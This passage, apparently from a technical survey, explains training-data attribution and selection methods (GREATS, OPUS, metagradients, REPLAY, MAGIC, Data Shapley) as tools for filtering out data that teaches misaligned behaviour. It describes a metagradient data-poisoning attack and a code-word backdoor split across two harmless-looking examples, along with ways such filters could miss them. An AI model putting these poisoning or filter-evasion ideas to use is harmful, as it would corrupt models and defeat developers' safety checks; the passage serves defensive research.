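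Most of the savings come from computing the dot products without forming the full gradients. Like EK-FAC and LoGra, GREATS works with a layer's input a and the gradient b at its output. For two tokens, the dot product of the full gradients equals (a · a′)(b · b′). For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this takes two dot products of length 4,096 instead of one of length 16.8 million. Longer texts require a sum over pairs of tokens. The backward pass that computes the training gradients already provides the vectors, so scoring needs no separate pass for each candidate.

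On a small GPT model, ordinary training processed 76.2 examples per second, GREATS 71.3, and a version that formed every gradient 4.2.

Wang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on half of each batch, using five validation examples to choose which half. The model answered 54.2% of questions correctly across nine academic subjects, compared with 50.4% after training on every example. The same method raised Mistral 7B's score on a multilingual question-answering test by only 0.7 points.

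With just two validation examples, GREATS beat ordinary training on test perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The researchers suggest that the validation questions had an unusual format and that GREATS selected training examples that taught that format. A safety filter guided by a few harmful answers could likewise sort training examples by format.

### What the optimiser changes

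The dot product assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. This optimiser keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, called momentum, and another of its squared gradient. It moves each parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second, so a parameter with a history of large gradients moves less for a given current gradient.

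AdamW's scaling can reverse a forecast. Suppose a model has two parameters, ∇φ is (1, 1) and the candidate's gradient is (3, −1). The dot product is 2, so the forecast is that φ will fall. If the typical gradient sizes for the two parameters are 10 and 1, AdamW scales the candidate's gradient to (0.3, −1). The dot product becomes −0.7, and the update raises φ.

Momentum also spreads an example's effect over many updates. With a common setting, a gradient enters the running average with a weight of 0.1, which falls to 0.09 at the next update and 0.081 at the one after that. If the scaling stays constant, the example's own update applies only a tenth of its total contribution, and the first ten updates together apply about 65%. The same example moves the model further at the peak of the learning-rate schedule than during warm-up or near the end. This affects comparisons between examples from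 different stages of training, but not the ranking within a batch.

In *OPUS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) correct for the optimiser's scaling. They apply its current scaling to each candidate's gradient before taking the dot product, and hold its running averages fixed while scoring a batch. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on 30 billion tokens, using the Muon optimiser for most of its weight matrices. The model averaged 41.75 on ten benchmarks, compared with 40.29 for random selection.

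OPUS adds only 4.7% to training compute, partly because it scores each 6,144-token sequence using just 512 of its tokens. Those tokens may be enough to judge general quality, but a safety filter built this way could miss a harmful passage elsewhere in the sequence.

### Why a short horizon can mislead

Even a correct forecast of the next update may predict the trained model poorly, because later updates can erase the example's effect. Under plain gradient descent, each later update multiplies the change that the example made to the parameters by approximately I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss on that update's batch. In a direction with curvature h, the change is multiplied by 1 − ηh, so it fades faster where the other training data constrain the model more strongly.

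Suppose example A changes φ by 10, and each later update multiplies that effect by 0.9. Example B changes φ by only 1, but each later update multiplies its effect by 0.999.

| Later updates | Remaining effect of A: 10 × 0.9ᴷ | Remaining effect of B: 0.999ᴷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 0.990 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.975 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.951 |
| 500 | about 0 | 0.606 |

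In a one-step forecast, A is ten times as important as B, and A still ranks first in a ten-step forecast. From the 23rd update onwards B has the larger effect, and after 50 updates its effect is about 18 times as large as A's. Effects that fade at different rates could also help explain why Li and colleagues' short-horizon rankings were so weakly related to the ranking based on full re-optimisation.

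This could matter for examples that teach misaligned traits. If nothing else in the dataset contradicts such a trait, later updates probably won't remove it, so a small change towards it may last longer than a large change that other examples correct.

Effects can also grow where the curvature is negative, because 1 − ηh is then greater than 1. A factor of 1.01 per update would multiply an effect by about 145 over 500 updates.

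### The K-step lookahead loop

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, make the horizon an adjustable number, K. Their selection loop needs a candidate batch size N, a smaller training batch size B, the horizon K and a validation set V. It runs as follows:

1. Initialise the model's parameters.
2. Begin a loop over the training steps.
3. Draw N candidates from the data. In the handwritten-digit experiments, N was 64.
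4. Go through the candidates one at a time.
5. Score each candidate by how much training on it now would reduce the loss on V, evaluated K steps later.
6. End the pass over the candidates.
7. Keep the B candidates with the highest scores. In the digit experiments, B was 32.
8. Update the model on those B candidates.
9. Return to step 3 with the updated model, until training ends.
10. Return the trained model.

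Nearly all the computation happens in step 5. For each candidate, the loop computes the small parameter change that the candidate would cause, carries that change forward through K updates with a linear approximation, and takes the dot product of the result with the current gradient of the loss on V. This avoids training a separate copy of the model for each candidate. For a safety filter, V could contain malicious answers, and step 7 would keep the candidates with the lowest scores, but Deng and colleagues tested only ordinary task performance.

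With K = 0, the score is the one GREATS uses before it corrects for similar examples. At the other extreme, K covers all the remaining updates. Calculating that score during training takes too much compute, so the researchers approximate it "offline" by completing a training run, scoring the examples along its recorded path and retraining on those they select.

### Sources of error

To check the forecasts, Deng and colleagues repeated training runs with the same sequence of batches but left one example out of one update. They divide the difference between forecast and result into three parts. Configuration error arises when the formula does not match the training procedure, for instance when it is written for a different optimiser. Algorithm error comes from approximations such as treating each update as linear. System error, which was small, comes from rounding and from variation between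 GPU runs.

The main configuration error was using formulas that assume plain gradient descent for models trained with AdamW. The researchers therefore derived a version for AdamW that tracks an example's effect through both of the optimiser's running averages as well as the parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between the forecast and measured effects for these models.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
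|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Small network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When they trained the models with plain gradient descent instead, the older formula did better by similarly wide margins, so the advantage comes from matching the formula to the optimiser.

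With the right optimiser, most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of updates between the example and the end of training. At a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the GPT-2 training set, which raised the number of updates from 48 to 96, cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. At 0.00001, the correlation fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. Real fine-tuning runs often last thousands of updates, so these figures give little reason to trust a linear forecast over a whole run at a high learning rate.

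The researchers also derived a formula that estimates, without retraining, how wrong each forecast is likely to be. On two small image networks, the estimates had a rank correlation with the true error of between 0.83 and 0.89. A filter could use these estimates to pick out the candidates that need a closer check.

The AdamW version needs about three times the computation and working memory of the older formula. Calculating it over all p parameters of a model would require a table with 3p² entries, or 3 × 10¹⁸ for a billion-parameter model. Deng and colleagues therefore restrict the calculation to random subsets of the parameters and average the results. For Llama, they used ten subsets of 256 parameters each, a tiny fraction of the model.

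### Choosing the horizon

A longer horizon captures more of an example's lasting effect but adds more approximation error. On the digit task, Deng and colleagues tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 updates. The best horizon was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Since 25 was the longest they tried, the best horizon at the lowest rate may be longer. A horizon of 25 covers less than 2% of a run of roughly 1,560 updates.

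They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on a sample of Tulu 3, keeping half of each candidate batch. The best horizon for this task was only two updates. Lower perplexity is better:

| Selection method | Test perplexity, full fine-tuning | Test perplexity, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.15 | 1.96 |
| Plain gradient descent formula, during training | 2.03 | 1.81 |
| AdamW formula, offline | 1.96 | 1.87 |
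| AdamW formula, during training | 1.89 | 1.76 |

The two AdamW methods had nearly the same result when they kept 80% of each batch, at 1.93 during training and 1.94 offline with full fine-tuning. None of these comparisons includes random selection, so they show which forecast works better but not how much any forecast improves on using none.

They advise matching the formula to the optimiser, selecting examples during training with a short or moderate horizon, and tuning that horizon together with the learning rate. Offline selection can still be competitive when the learning rate is low, the run is short or the model is late in fine-tuning.

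This advice is consistent with the calculation for examples A and B. Short horizons performed better because the long forecasts were inaccurate, but short forecasts still miss effects that fade slowly, however well they perform on average. Metagradients avoid this tradeoff between accuracy and horizon length by differentiating through the whole training run.

### Training a network to select data

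Scoring every candidate with gradients takes a lot of compute, and the score for one example doesn't directly help score another. A developer could instead train a small selection network that takes features of an example and outputs its data weight. Developers usually train this network with one-step lookahead, adjusting its parameters so that the main model's next update lowers the validation loss.

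*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (Du, Zhao and Li, 2026) found that training a selection network this way often works badly. The researchers trained image classifiers on mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested them on images from a different distribution. Without selection, average accuracy was 68.26%. An earlier selection network, MetaWeightNet, raised it by only 0.62 points, and a network that received the raw images did slightly worse than no selection.

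They attribute the difficulty partly to competition between examples. An example gains weight if its gradient aligns with the validation gradient better than the batch's weighted average does. If three equally weighted examples have alignments of 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2, so the first gains weight and the last loses it. This raises the average above 2, so the middle example starts to lose weight even though training on it would help.

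Du and colleagues prove that if the alignments stay fixed, one example eventually receives all the weight. In practice the alignments change, because an example's gradient shrinks as the model learns it, but a single example in a batch of 64 or 256 still received between 5% and 25% of the total weight. The selection network's training signal then depends heavily on which example happens to dominate. The signal-to-noise ratio of the selection network's gradients was about a tenth of that of the classifier's gradients.

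The selection network also could not predict whether an example would be useful from the raw image or the training loss alone, so the researchers gave it features such as the example's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the training and validation sets, its distance from the centre of its class, and how often an earlier classifier had learned and then forgotten it. They also increased the batch size to 1,024, which reduces the influence of any one example.

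With both changes, average accuracy rose to 73.75%. It fell to 70.96% with a batch size of 64 and to 68.20% with raw images as input, so the large batch did not help without informative features. A simpler method, which trained a classifier on the validation set and discarded the training images it scored poorly, reached 70.86%.

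## Metagradients: differentiating through the whole training run

A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's behaviour measure with respect to choices that its developers make before training. When those choices are the data weights w, the metagradient has one entry per example:

gᵢ = ∂φ(A(w)) / ∂wᵢ

Each entry gᵢ of the metagradient is the rate at which φ, measured at the end of training, changes as the weight of example i increases. Removing the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the forecast effect of removal is −gᵢ. Influence functions approximate this derivative by assuming that training has reached a minimum, and lookahead methods do so by stopping after a few updates. Computing the metagradient means differentiating through every optimiser update.

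### Working backwards through the updates

Let sₜ be the state of training after t updates. With plain gradient descent the state is just the parameters, while with AdamW it also includes the two running averages. Each update computes the next state from the current one and the data weights:

sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w), for t = 0, …, T − 1

Let Δₜ be the derivative of φ with respect to sₜ, which describes how the finished model's behaviour would respond if the state at step t shifted slightly and training then continued as before. At the end of training, Δ_T is simply ∇φ. The chain rule gives each earlier value from the one after it, and the metagradient adds up the effect of the weights at every update:

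Δₜ = Δₜ₊₁ · ∂hₜ/∂sₜ

g = Σₜ Δₜ₊₁ · ∂hₜ/∂w

For plain gradient descent, ∂hₜ/∂sₜ is I − ηHₜ, the same factor that makes an example's effect fade or grow over later updates. An update that uses example i contributes −η Δₜ₊₁ · ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ) to gᵢ. Apart from the sign, TracIn computes the same sum with ∇φ(θₜ) in place of Δₜ₊₁, so it ignores how later updates change the example's effect.

Take again the model that predicts y as θx, with θ = 1 and η = 0.05. It trains first on example A (x = 2, y = 4) and then on example B (x = 1, y = 3), so θ moves from 1 to 1.4 and then to 1.56. Let φ be the squared error on x = 10, y = 20, which ends at 19.36 with a gradient of −88. The backward calculation has two steps:

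1. Δ₂ = −88. Example B moved θ by 0.16, so its metagradient is 0.16 × (−88) = −14.08.
2. The loss on B has a curvature of 2, so Δ₁ = −88 × (1 − 0.05 × 2) = −79.2. Example A moved θ by 0.4, so its metagradient is 0.4 × (−79.2) = −31.68.

The forecast rise in φ from removing A is therefore 31.68. Training on B alone actually takes θ to 1.2 and φ to 64, a rise of 44.64. The derivative is exact, but the forecast is off because removing an example is a large change and φ is curved. Lowering A's weight by only a tenth gives a forecast rise of 3.17 and a true rise of 3.30.

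### Recomputing states instead of storing them

The backward calculation needs the states in reverse order. For a model with 2 billion parameters trained with AdamW, one state takes about 24 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, so storing a thousand would take 24 terabytes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training. This works only if the rerun repeats the original exactly, with the same data order and random choices.

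REPLAY divides training into k segments, then divides each segment again, until the pieces are k updates long. With T = 1,000 updates and k = 10, it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Run training and save every hundredth state.
2. Go to the last saved state, 900, and rerun the updates after it, saving every tenth state.
3. Go to state 990 and rerun the last ten updates, saving every state.
4. Work backwards through those ten updates, delete their states, and continue from state 980.
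5. When the whole segment is finished, move to state 800 and repeat.

This requires storing about k log_k(T) states (30 here) and 1 + log_k(T) training runs (4 here). A larger k uses more storage but less time. With k = 32, it would need about 64 states and 3 runs.

Each backward step must also differentiate an update that already contains a gradient. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times the operations of an ordinary backward pass, and the specialised software that speeds up normal training does not yet support it. In practice, computing one metagradient takes three to five times the resources of training the model, according to Ilyas and Engstrom.

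### Why an exact derivative can be useless

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, many of the metagradients were infinite and most did not help improve the data. Values can become infinite because Δ is multiplied by one factor for each update. If Δ grows by 0.45% at each step, it exceeds the largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, in fewer than 20,000 steps.

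A finite metagradient can also be misleading. If a tiny change in the data weights changes the course of training, φ is a jagged function of the weights, and its slope at one point reveals little about nearby points. Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure "metasmooth" if the slope changes slowly. To measure this, they train three models, one on the original data, one after a small shift to the data, and one after a second shift in the same direction. For each parameter, they record +1 if it moved the same way both times and −1 if it reversed. The average, weighted by how much each parameter moved, is the procedure's smoothness score.

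They then try a fixed list of changes to the training procedure and keep the combination with the best score. For an image classifier, the most important changes were normalising each layer's values before the nonlinear step instead of after it, and scaling down the network's final output. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the best ones. Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler remedy, which is to train normally for a few hundred updates before starting to differentiate. The metagradient then leaves out the effect of the earlier data, but this matters little in fine-tuning because the run already starts from a trained model.

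Forecasts made with a modified, smooth training procedure must also hold for standard training. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with a data-poisoning attack, using metagradients to alter 2.5% of a classifier's training images so that it would make as many mistakes as possible. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% with the smooth procedure, and from 92.8% to 82.6% when they used the same altered images in standard training. The best earlier attack had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

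*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) extends the idea to text by training a language model to write examples and rewarding it according to their metagradients. In one experiment, training on these examples encoded a QR code in the target model's weights. The choice of optimiser mattered, as it did for Deng and colleagues. When the metagradient was computed for plain gradient descent, the generated data failed to improve the target model, even if that model later trained with Adam.

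### Choosing data by metagradient descent

A metagradient shows which way to move the data weights, and a developer can move them repeatedly. Engstrom and colleagues call this metagradient descent. To select a dataset, they let cᵢ be the number of copies of example i and repeat four steps, beginning with a random selection:

1. Train a model on the current selection.
2. Use REPLAY to compute how the loss on a small target set would change if one chosen update included a tiny extra amount of each candidate.
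3. Draw a random share of the candidates. Add one copy of each candidate that would lower the loss and remove one copy of each that would raise it, without going below zero.
4. Return to the first step with the new selection.

The second step scores every candidate in the pool, including those with no copies in the current selection. It therefore forecasts the effect of adding an example the model has not trained on, which an admission filter needs to do.

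Engstrom and colleagues tested the loop on DataComp, a competition in which entrants choose data from a fixed pool of captioned images to train a model with the organisers' procedure. On the smallest version, they beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry beat randomly chosen data.

They also selected fine-tuning data for Gemma 2B, a small language model, from a pool of 270,679 examples. Training on the selected data gave 36.7% accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 35.2% after training on the whole pool. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy was 42.5% compared with 41.2%. LESS, an earlier selection method, reached 35.2% on BBH and 41.8% on MMLU. These gains are small for a method that trains the model many times. The selection also showed signs of overfitting, since the loop adjusts hundreds of thousands of counts to suit a handful of target examples.

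### MAGIC: the exact influence for one run

Ilyas and Engstrom use the same derivative for attribution. Their method, MAGIC, trains a model with every weight at 1, computes the metagradient once, and forecasts φ for any other weights with a straight line:

φ(A(w)) ≈ φ(A(1)) + Σᵢ gᵢ (wᵢ − 1)

MAGIC fixes the random starting point and the order of the data, which removes the error that no forecast could avoid when training is random.

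When a random 1% of the training data was removed, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for an image classifier, while TRAK and EK-FAC, the best earlier methods, reached at most about 0.25. For Gemma 2B after instruction tuning, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two did no better than chance. The test favours MAGIC because the retrained models shared the random choices of the run MAGIC differentiated, whereas TRAK averages over several runs to predict a typical one. Even so, the results show that a first-order forecast can be very accurate for a neural network if the derivative is right.

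The accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. In a replication, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 0.91 for an image classifier with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the score was above 0.99 at both levels.

Random removals are also easier to forecast than the removals a filter makes, because a filter tends to remove many similar examples together and the straight line treats their effects as separate. Gunn (2026) raises this objection in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* and proposes adding higher-order terms, which describe how examples act in combination. There are far too many of these terms to store, so Gunn's method repeats training with the data weights perturbed in random directions and keeps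 a summary of how the result curves. It can predict a model's output to within any chosen error ε, but it needs on the order of 1/ε² times the compute and storage of ordinary training, or at least about a hundred times as much for an error of 0.1. The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, which Gunn has checked only on a minimal language model.

### Forecasts for many behaviours

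One metagradient estimates the effect of every training example, but on only one measure of behaviour. A filter that averages the loss over thousands of malicious answers needs only one metagradient, because the average is one number. A developer who wants separate forecasts for 500 behaviours would need 500 backward passes through training. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate how each demonstration affects a single measure of a robot's performance.

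Chen and colleagues reduce the number of backward passes needed. Because differentiation is linear, a pass that starts from any weighted mixture of the 500 gradients returns the same mixture of the 500 sets of influence scores. They run passes on a limited number of well-chosen mixtures, then estimate the separate scores from what the mixtures have in common. Their SPELL algorithm chooses mixtures so that a few behaviours with large influence scores do not dominate the rest.

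| Backward passes for 500 measures | Score, image classifier | Score, language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50, with SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, with SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, with MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

These are linear datamodeling scores with 1% of the data removed. Random mixtures scored 0.25 and 0.32 with 50 passes. SPELL did better, but cutting the compute to a tenth lost well over half of the accuracy.

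### How much of a run the derivative can cover

MAGIC's best results come from short runs or fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models that learned a skill from scratch. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats, including worked examples and isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176. They tested the models on adding and then multiplying, two operations that the training data never combined in that order.

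Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 updates, Δ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of Δ during the backward pass made every score finite, but the scores still predicted retraining hardly better than chance, at 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs.

Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues restarted the larger model from four saved checkpoints, trained it for 100 more updates each time and differentiated only through those updates. The linear datamodeling score was 0.99 in three windows and at least 0.86 in the fourth. A dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the windows where they tried it. When they extended a window on the smaller model to 400 updates, the metagradient score fell to −0.08, though the smaller batches in the longer window may have contributed.

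A ranking that was accurate for one training run was nearly useless for another. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser and rescored the same blocks of text, the rank correlation between the old and new scores never exceeded 0.09. This is a serious problem for filtering, because training on the filtered data is always a different run from the one that produced the scores.

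The patterns across formats did carry over. Worked examples and isolated facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and just as common among the most harmful 5%. Lee and colleagues then deleted one format at a time. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, and without isolated facts it solved 126. When they deleted the same amount of data at random, it solved 148. The test favored worked examples because it used their format. The results suggest that a filter should learn which kinds of examples to reject instead of relying on the scores of single examples.

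### Learning a rule that assigns the weights

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use metagradients to learn such a rule. They train reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and learn from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one. Their main training set has 155,577 such pairs from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. They target a more carefully labelled set of 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, and test on another 6,796.

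Their rule takes an embedding of each example, a list of 4,608 numbers that an existing model computes from the prompt and the two responses, and turns it into a data weight:

w(z) = log(1 + exp(a · e(z) + b))

Here e(z) is the embedding, and a and b together contain the 4,609 numbers that the method learns. The formula keeps every weight positive. It also assigns weights to examples that arrive later, which learning a separate weight for each example would not do. A developer can therefore use it to judge new data without computing more metagradients.

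Driss and colleagues also avoid differentiating through the whole run. They split it into K segments and repeat the following steps:

1. Compute the data weights from the current rule.
2. Train the model through the next segment with those weights.
3. Compute the metagradient of the target loss through that segment only.
4. Adjust the rule to lower the target loss, and continue to the next segment.
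5. After the last segment, reset the model and begin another pass.

Driss and colleagues usually used ten segments. At their batch size of 128, a pass through the full dataset takes about 1,215 updates, so each segment covers roughly 120 updates, close to the window lengths that worked for Lee and colleagues. Making the segments one or a few updates long significantly harmed the results. Driss and colleagues suggest this may explain why some earlier attempts to learn data weights, which relied on one-step reweighting, failed.

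In the main comparison, they learned a separate weight for each example and compared the result with methods that score the examples and discard the worst. The table gives the loss on the test pairs:

| Method | Keeping 10% of the data | Keeping 90% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 |

Learned weights, which keep all the data, reached a loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than equal weights. The best selection method, TRAK, reached 0.619. A model that gave both responses an equal chance would score 0.693, so all the methods scored within a narrow range. Learned weights also had the lowest loss on three other training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033.

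All three selection methods did worse than guessing when they kept only the top 10%. People had preferred the shorter response in 80.6% of the pairs that TracIn kept, compared with 40.3% in the full dataset, so the reward model may have learned to judge responses by their length. A safety filter that keeps only the highest-scoring examples could distort the model trained on them in the same way, even if each score were reasonable on its own.

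Driss and colleagues also tested the weights on data that someone might want to exclude. They mixed in 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, but didn't give the method the flags. The weights of these examples fell during training, and in almost all of the mixtures the weighted model recovered the performance lost to the bad data. The team also added synthetic preferences chosen by a language model, which matched the human ones 68% of the time. These improved on the human data alone only when the examples were weighted rather than counted equally.

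Driss and colleagues learned the weights on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and reused them unchanged for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Both separate and rule-based weights improved on equal weights at every size. A rule learned on 50,000 examples also helped when they applied it to the full Arena dataset, most of which had not been used to learn the rule. These results seem at odds with those of Lee and colleagues, whose rankings did not hold when the seed changed. One likely reason is that Driss and colleagues adjusted their weights over many segments and several passes, which may average out the randomness of a single run. Their data also mixed good and bad sources, a difference that would probably affect models of any size.

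*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) had already shown a similar transfer in pretraining. It trains a small network to rate text, using metagradients through just two updates. Ratings learned with 400-million-parameter models helped train models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. On poorly filtered web text, the ratings saved up to 46.6% of the compute needed to reach the same performance, but they helped little on text that others had already cleaned. Learning the ratings took 58.4% of the compute of one training run of a 1-billion-parameter model. Longer horizons made little difference, which appears to contradict Driss and colleagues, but *DataRater* tested at most eight updates. The ratings were also meant to help the model learn its own training distribution faster, a different aim that garbled text hinders at any horizon.

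Learning the weights takes several passes through training. On a set of 77,000 pairs, Driss and colleagues needed 58 GPU-hours before their method beat selection given the same compute. The weights can also overfit the target set. In several experiments with a target of 3,000 expert-level pairs, the first few adjustments lowered the test loss and later ones raised it, so the researchers used a separate set of 100 examples to decide when to stop.

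### Behaviours without a derivative

Every metagradient starts from ∇φ, so the behaviour measure φ must be differentiable. The loss on a fixed set of malicious answers is differentiable, but the share of a model's own answers that a judge considers malicious is not, because a small change in the model's parameters usually leaves the tokens it chooses the same.

A developer can replace such a measure with a smooth approximation. Driss and colleagues did this to make their reward models rank chatbots in the same order as Arena's visitors. Rank order changes in jumps, so they used a formula in which ranks shift gradually as scores change. With equal data weights, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.54. Optimizing the weights for the ordinary loss raised it to 0.57, and optimizing them for the smooth ranking raised it to 0.63. Training the reward model directly on the smooth ranking lowered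 the correlation to 0.33, so an approximation can be useful for choosing data even when it is a poor training objective.

Whether this works for misaligned behaviour is a separate matter, as neither Driss and colleagues nor Engstrom and colleagues used a safety measure as the target. The obvious candidate is the loss on chosen malicious answers, and even an exact metagradient would keep the blind spot that Li and colleagues found in that measure in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*

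## Data valuation: crediting examples that act together

Most of the forecasts described so far score one example at a time, with the other training data held fixed. But an example's effect on the model depends on which other examples the filter keeps. Data valuation, the study of how much each contributor's data are worth, accounts for this by averaging an example's effect over many possible sets of other examples.

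Let N be the full set of n candidates, and let v(S) be the behaviour measure φ of a model trained on a subset S. The marginal effect of example i on S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The leave-one-out value is the marginal effect on all the other examples together:

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N ∖ {i})

This is the counterfactual effect Δᵢ with every other data weight set to 1. Valuation papers usually use accuracy as v, so a high value is a reason to keep an example, whereas for a safety filter a high value is a reason to exclude it.

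### Redundant and complementary examples

Suppose there are only two candidates, A and B, and v is 1 if the trained model shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it does not.

| Examples admitted | v if A and B are redundant | v if A and B are complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A training set might contain redundant examples, such as two near-copies of the same malicious answer. Removing either one from the full set changes nothing because the other remains, so both have a leave-one-out value of 0. A filter that relies on these values keeps both, and the model misbehaves. Testing each example alone on the starting model would have caught them.

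If examples A and B are complementary, A might teach the model what a code word means and B might teach it to obey the code word. Each looks harmless when tested alone on the starting model, so a filter that tests them this way admits both. Each has a leave-one-out value of 1 when measured from the full set. A filter that uses those values rejects both, although rejecting one would have been enough and the other might have taught the model something useful.

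Gradients at the starting model can miss a complementary pair. Suppose φ = θ₁θ₂ and both parameters start at 0. Training on A moves θ₁ to 1, and training on B moves θ₂ to 1. The gradient of φ is zero at the start, so a one-step forecast gives each example a score of 0. Yet training on both raises φ to 1.

A filter can also test candidates in sequence, each together with those it has already admitted. It then rejects both redundant examples and only the second of the two complementary ones. This prevents the behaviour in both cases, but which complementary example the filter keeps depends only on the order of testing.

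### The Shapley value

The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. For training data, it is

sᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|), summed over all subsets S that exclude i

C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S, so the formula averages the marginal effects within each size, then averages over the n sizes. The result equals the average change in v from adding example i when the examples are added one at a time in a random order.

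If A and B are redundant, whichever comes first raises v by 1 and the other adds nothing, whereas if they are complementary, v rises by 1 only when the second is added. Each example comes first in half of the orders, so both have a Shapley value of 1/2 in either case. A filter that removes every example with a positive value prevents the behaviour in both cases, but it removes both complementary examples when removing one would be enough.

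Each example's share of the credit shrinks as the group grows. If any one of k examples is enough to cause the behaviour, or if all k are necessary, each has a value of 1/k. A filter with a cutoff of 0.01 would therefore admit 200 copies of the same harmful example, since each would have a value of 0.005. It would also admit the examples behind a behaviour spread over a whole dataset.

Four fairness axioms single out the Shapley value:

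- An example that never changes v has a value of zero.
- Two examples with the same marginal effect on every subset have the same value.
- If v is the sum of two measures, an example's value is the sum of its values for each.
- The values of all the examples add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total effect of the data.

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) lists only the first three axioms and argues that they determine the formula up to a constant. But leave-one-out values also satisfy those three. They fail the fourth because they add up to 0 in the redundant case and 2 in the complementary case, while the total effect is 1 in both. The fourth axiom makes sense for dividing a payment, but it isn't particularly necessary for filtering. Dropping it allows a wider family of values, called semivalues, which give different weights to small and large subsets.

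### Estimating the value by retraining

Ghorbani and Zou call the Shapley value of a training example its Data Shapley value. Calculating it exactly requires a trained model for every subset, which means more than a million models for 20 examples. They estimate it by sampling instead:

1. Put the examples in a random order.
2. Train a model on the first example, then on the first two, and so on, measuring v each time.
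3. Credit each example with the change in v when it joined.
4. Once v is close to its value for the full dataset, stop training and credit the remaining examples with zero.
5. Repeat with new orders and average the credits until they settle.

On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples, the estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.98 or higher. Estimates made by stopping each order after a quarter of the examples still had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those from complete orders.

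Retraining this way is too expensive for large language models. Adding Olmo 3's fine-tuning prompts one at a time in a single order, and retraining after each, would cost about half of the $41 billion estimated earlier for leave-one-out retraining, because the runs would use half of the data on average. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also consider retraining too costly for online reinforcement learning, where each record also affects the data the model collects next.

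On small problems, the values were good at finding bad data. Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabelled 10% to 20% of the examples in three datasets, then inspected the examples from the lowest value upwards. This found the wrong labels sooner than using leave-one-out values, which did about as well as random inspection on two of the three datasets. They also trained a skin-lesion classifier on 1,155 images from a web search. Deleting the images with negative values and weighting the others by value raised accuracy on expert-labelled images from 29.6% to 37.8%.

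They also used the values to choose new data. They trained a second model to predict a patient record's value from its contents, then applied it to 2,000 new records. Adding the records with the highest predicted values improved a cancer prediction model faster than adding records at random. An admission filter could work the same way, running the compute-heavy calculation on only a small sample.

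Values calculated with one kind of model may not hold for another, which matters for filters that use a proxy model. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 health centres for ten cancer prediction tasks. The rank correlation between the values for logistic regression and random forest averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.18 to 0.80.

### Accumulating values during one training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by treating each update as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. Here v(S) is the change in φ if the update uses only the examples in S. Because of the third axiom, an example's values from all the updates can simply be added up. They call the result In-Run Data Shapley. To second order, the value of example z in one update is

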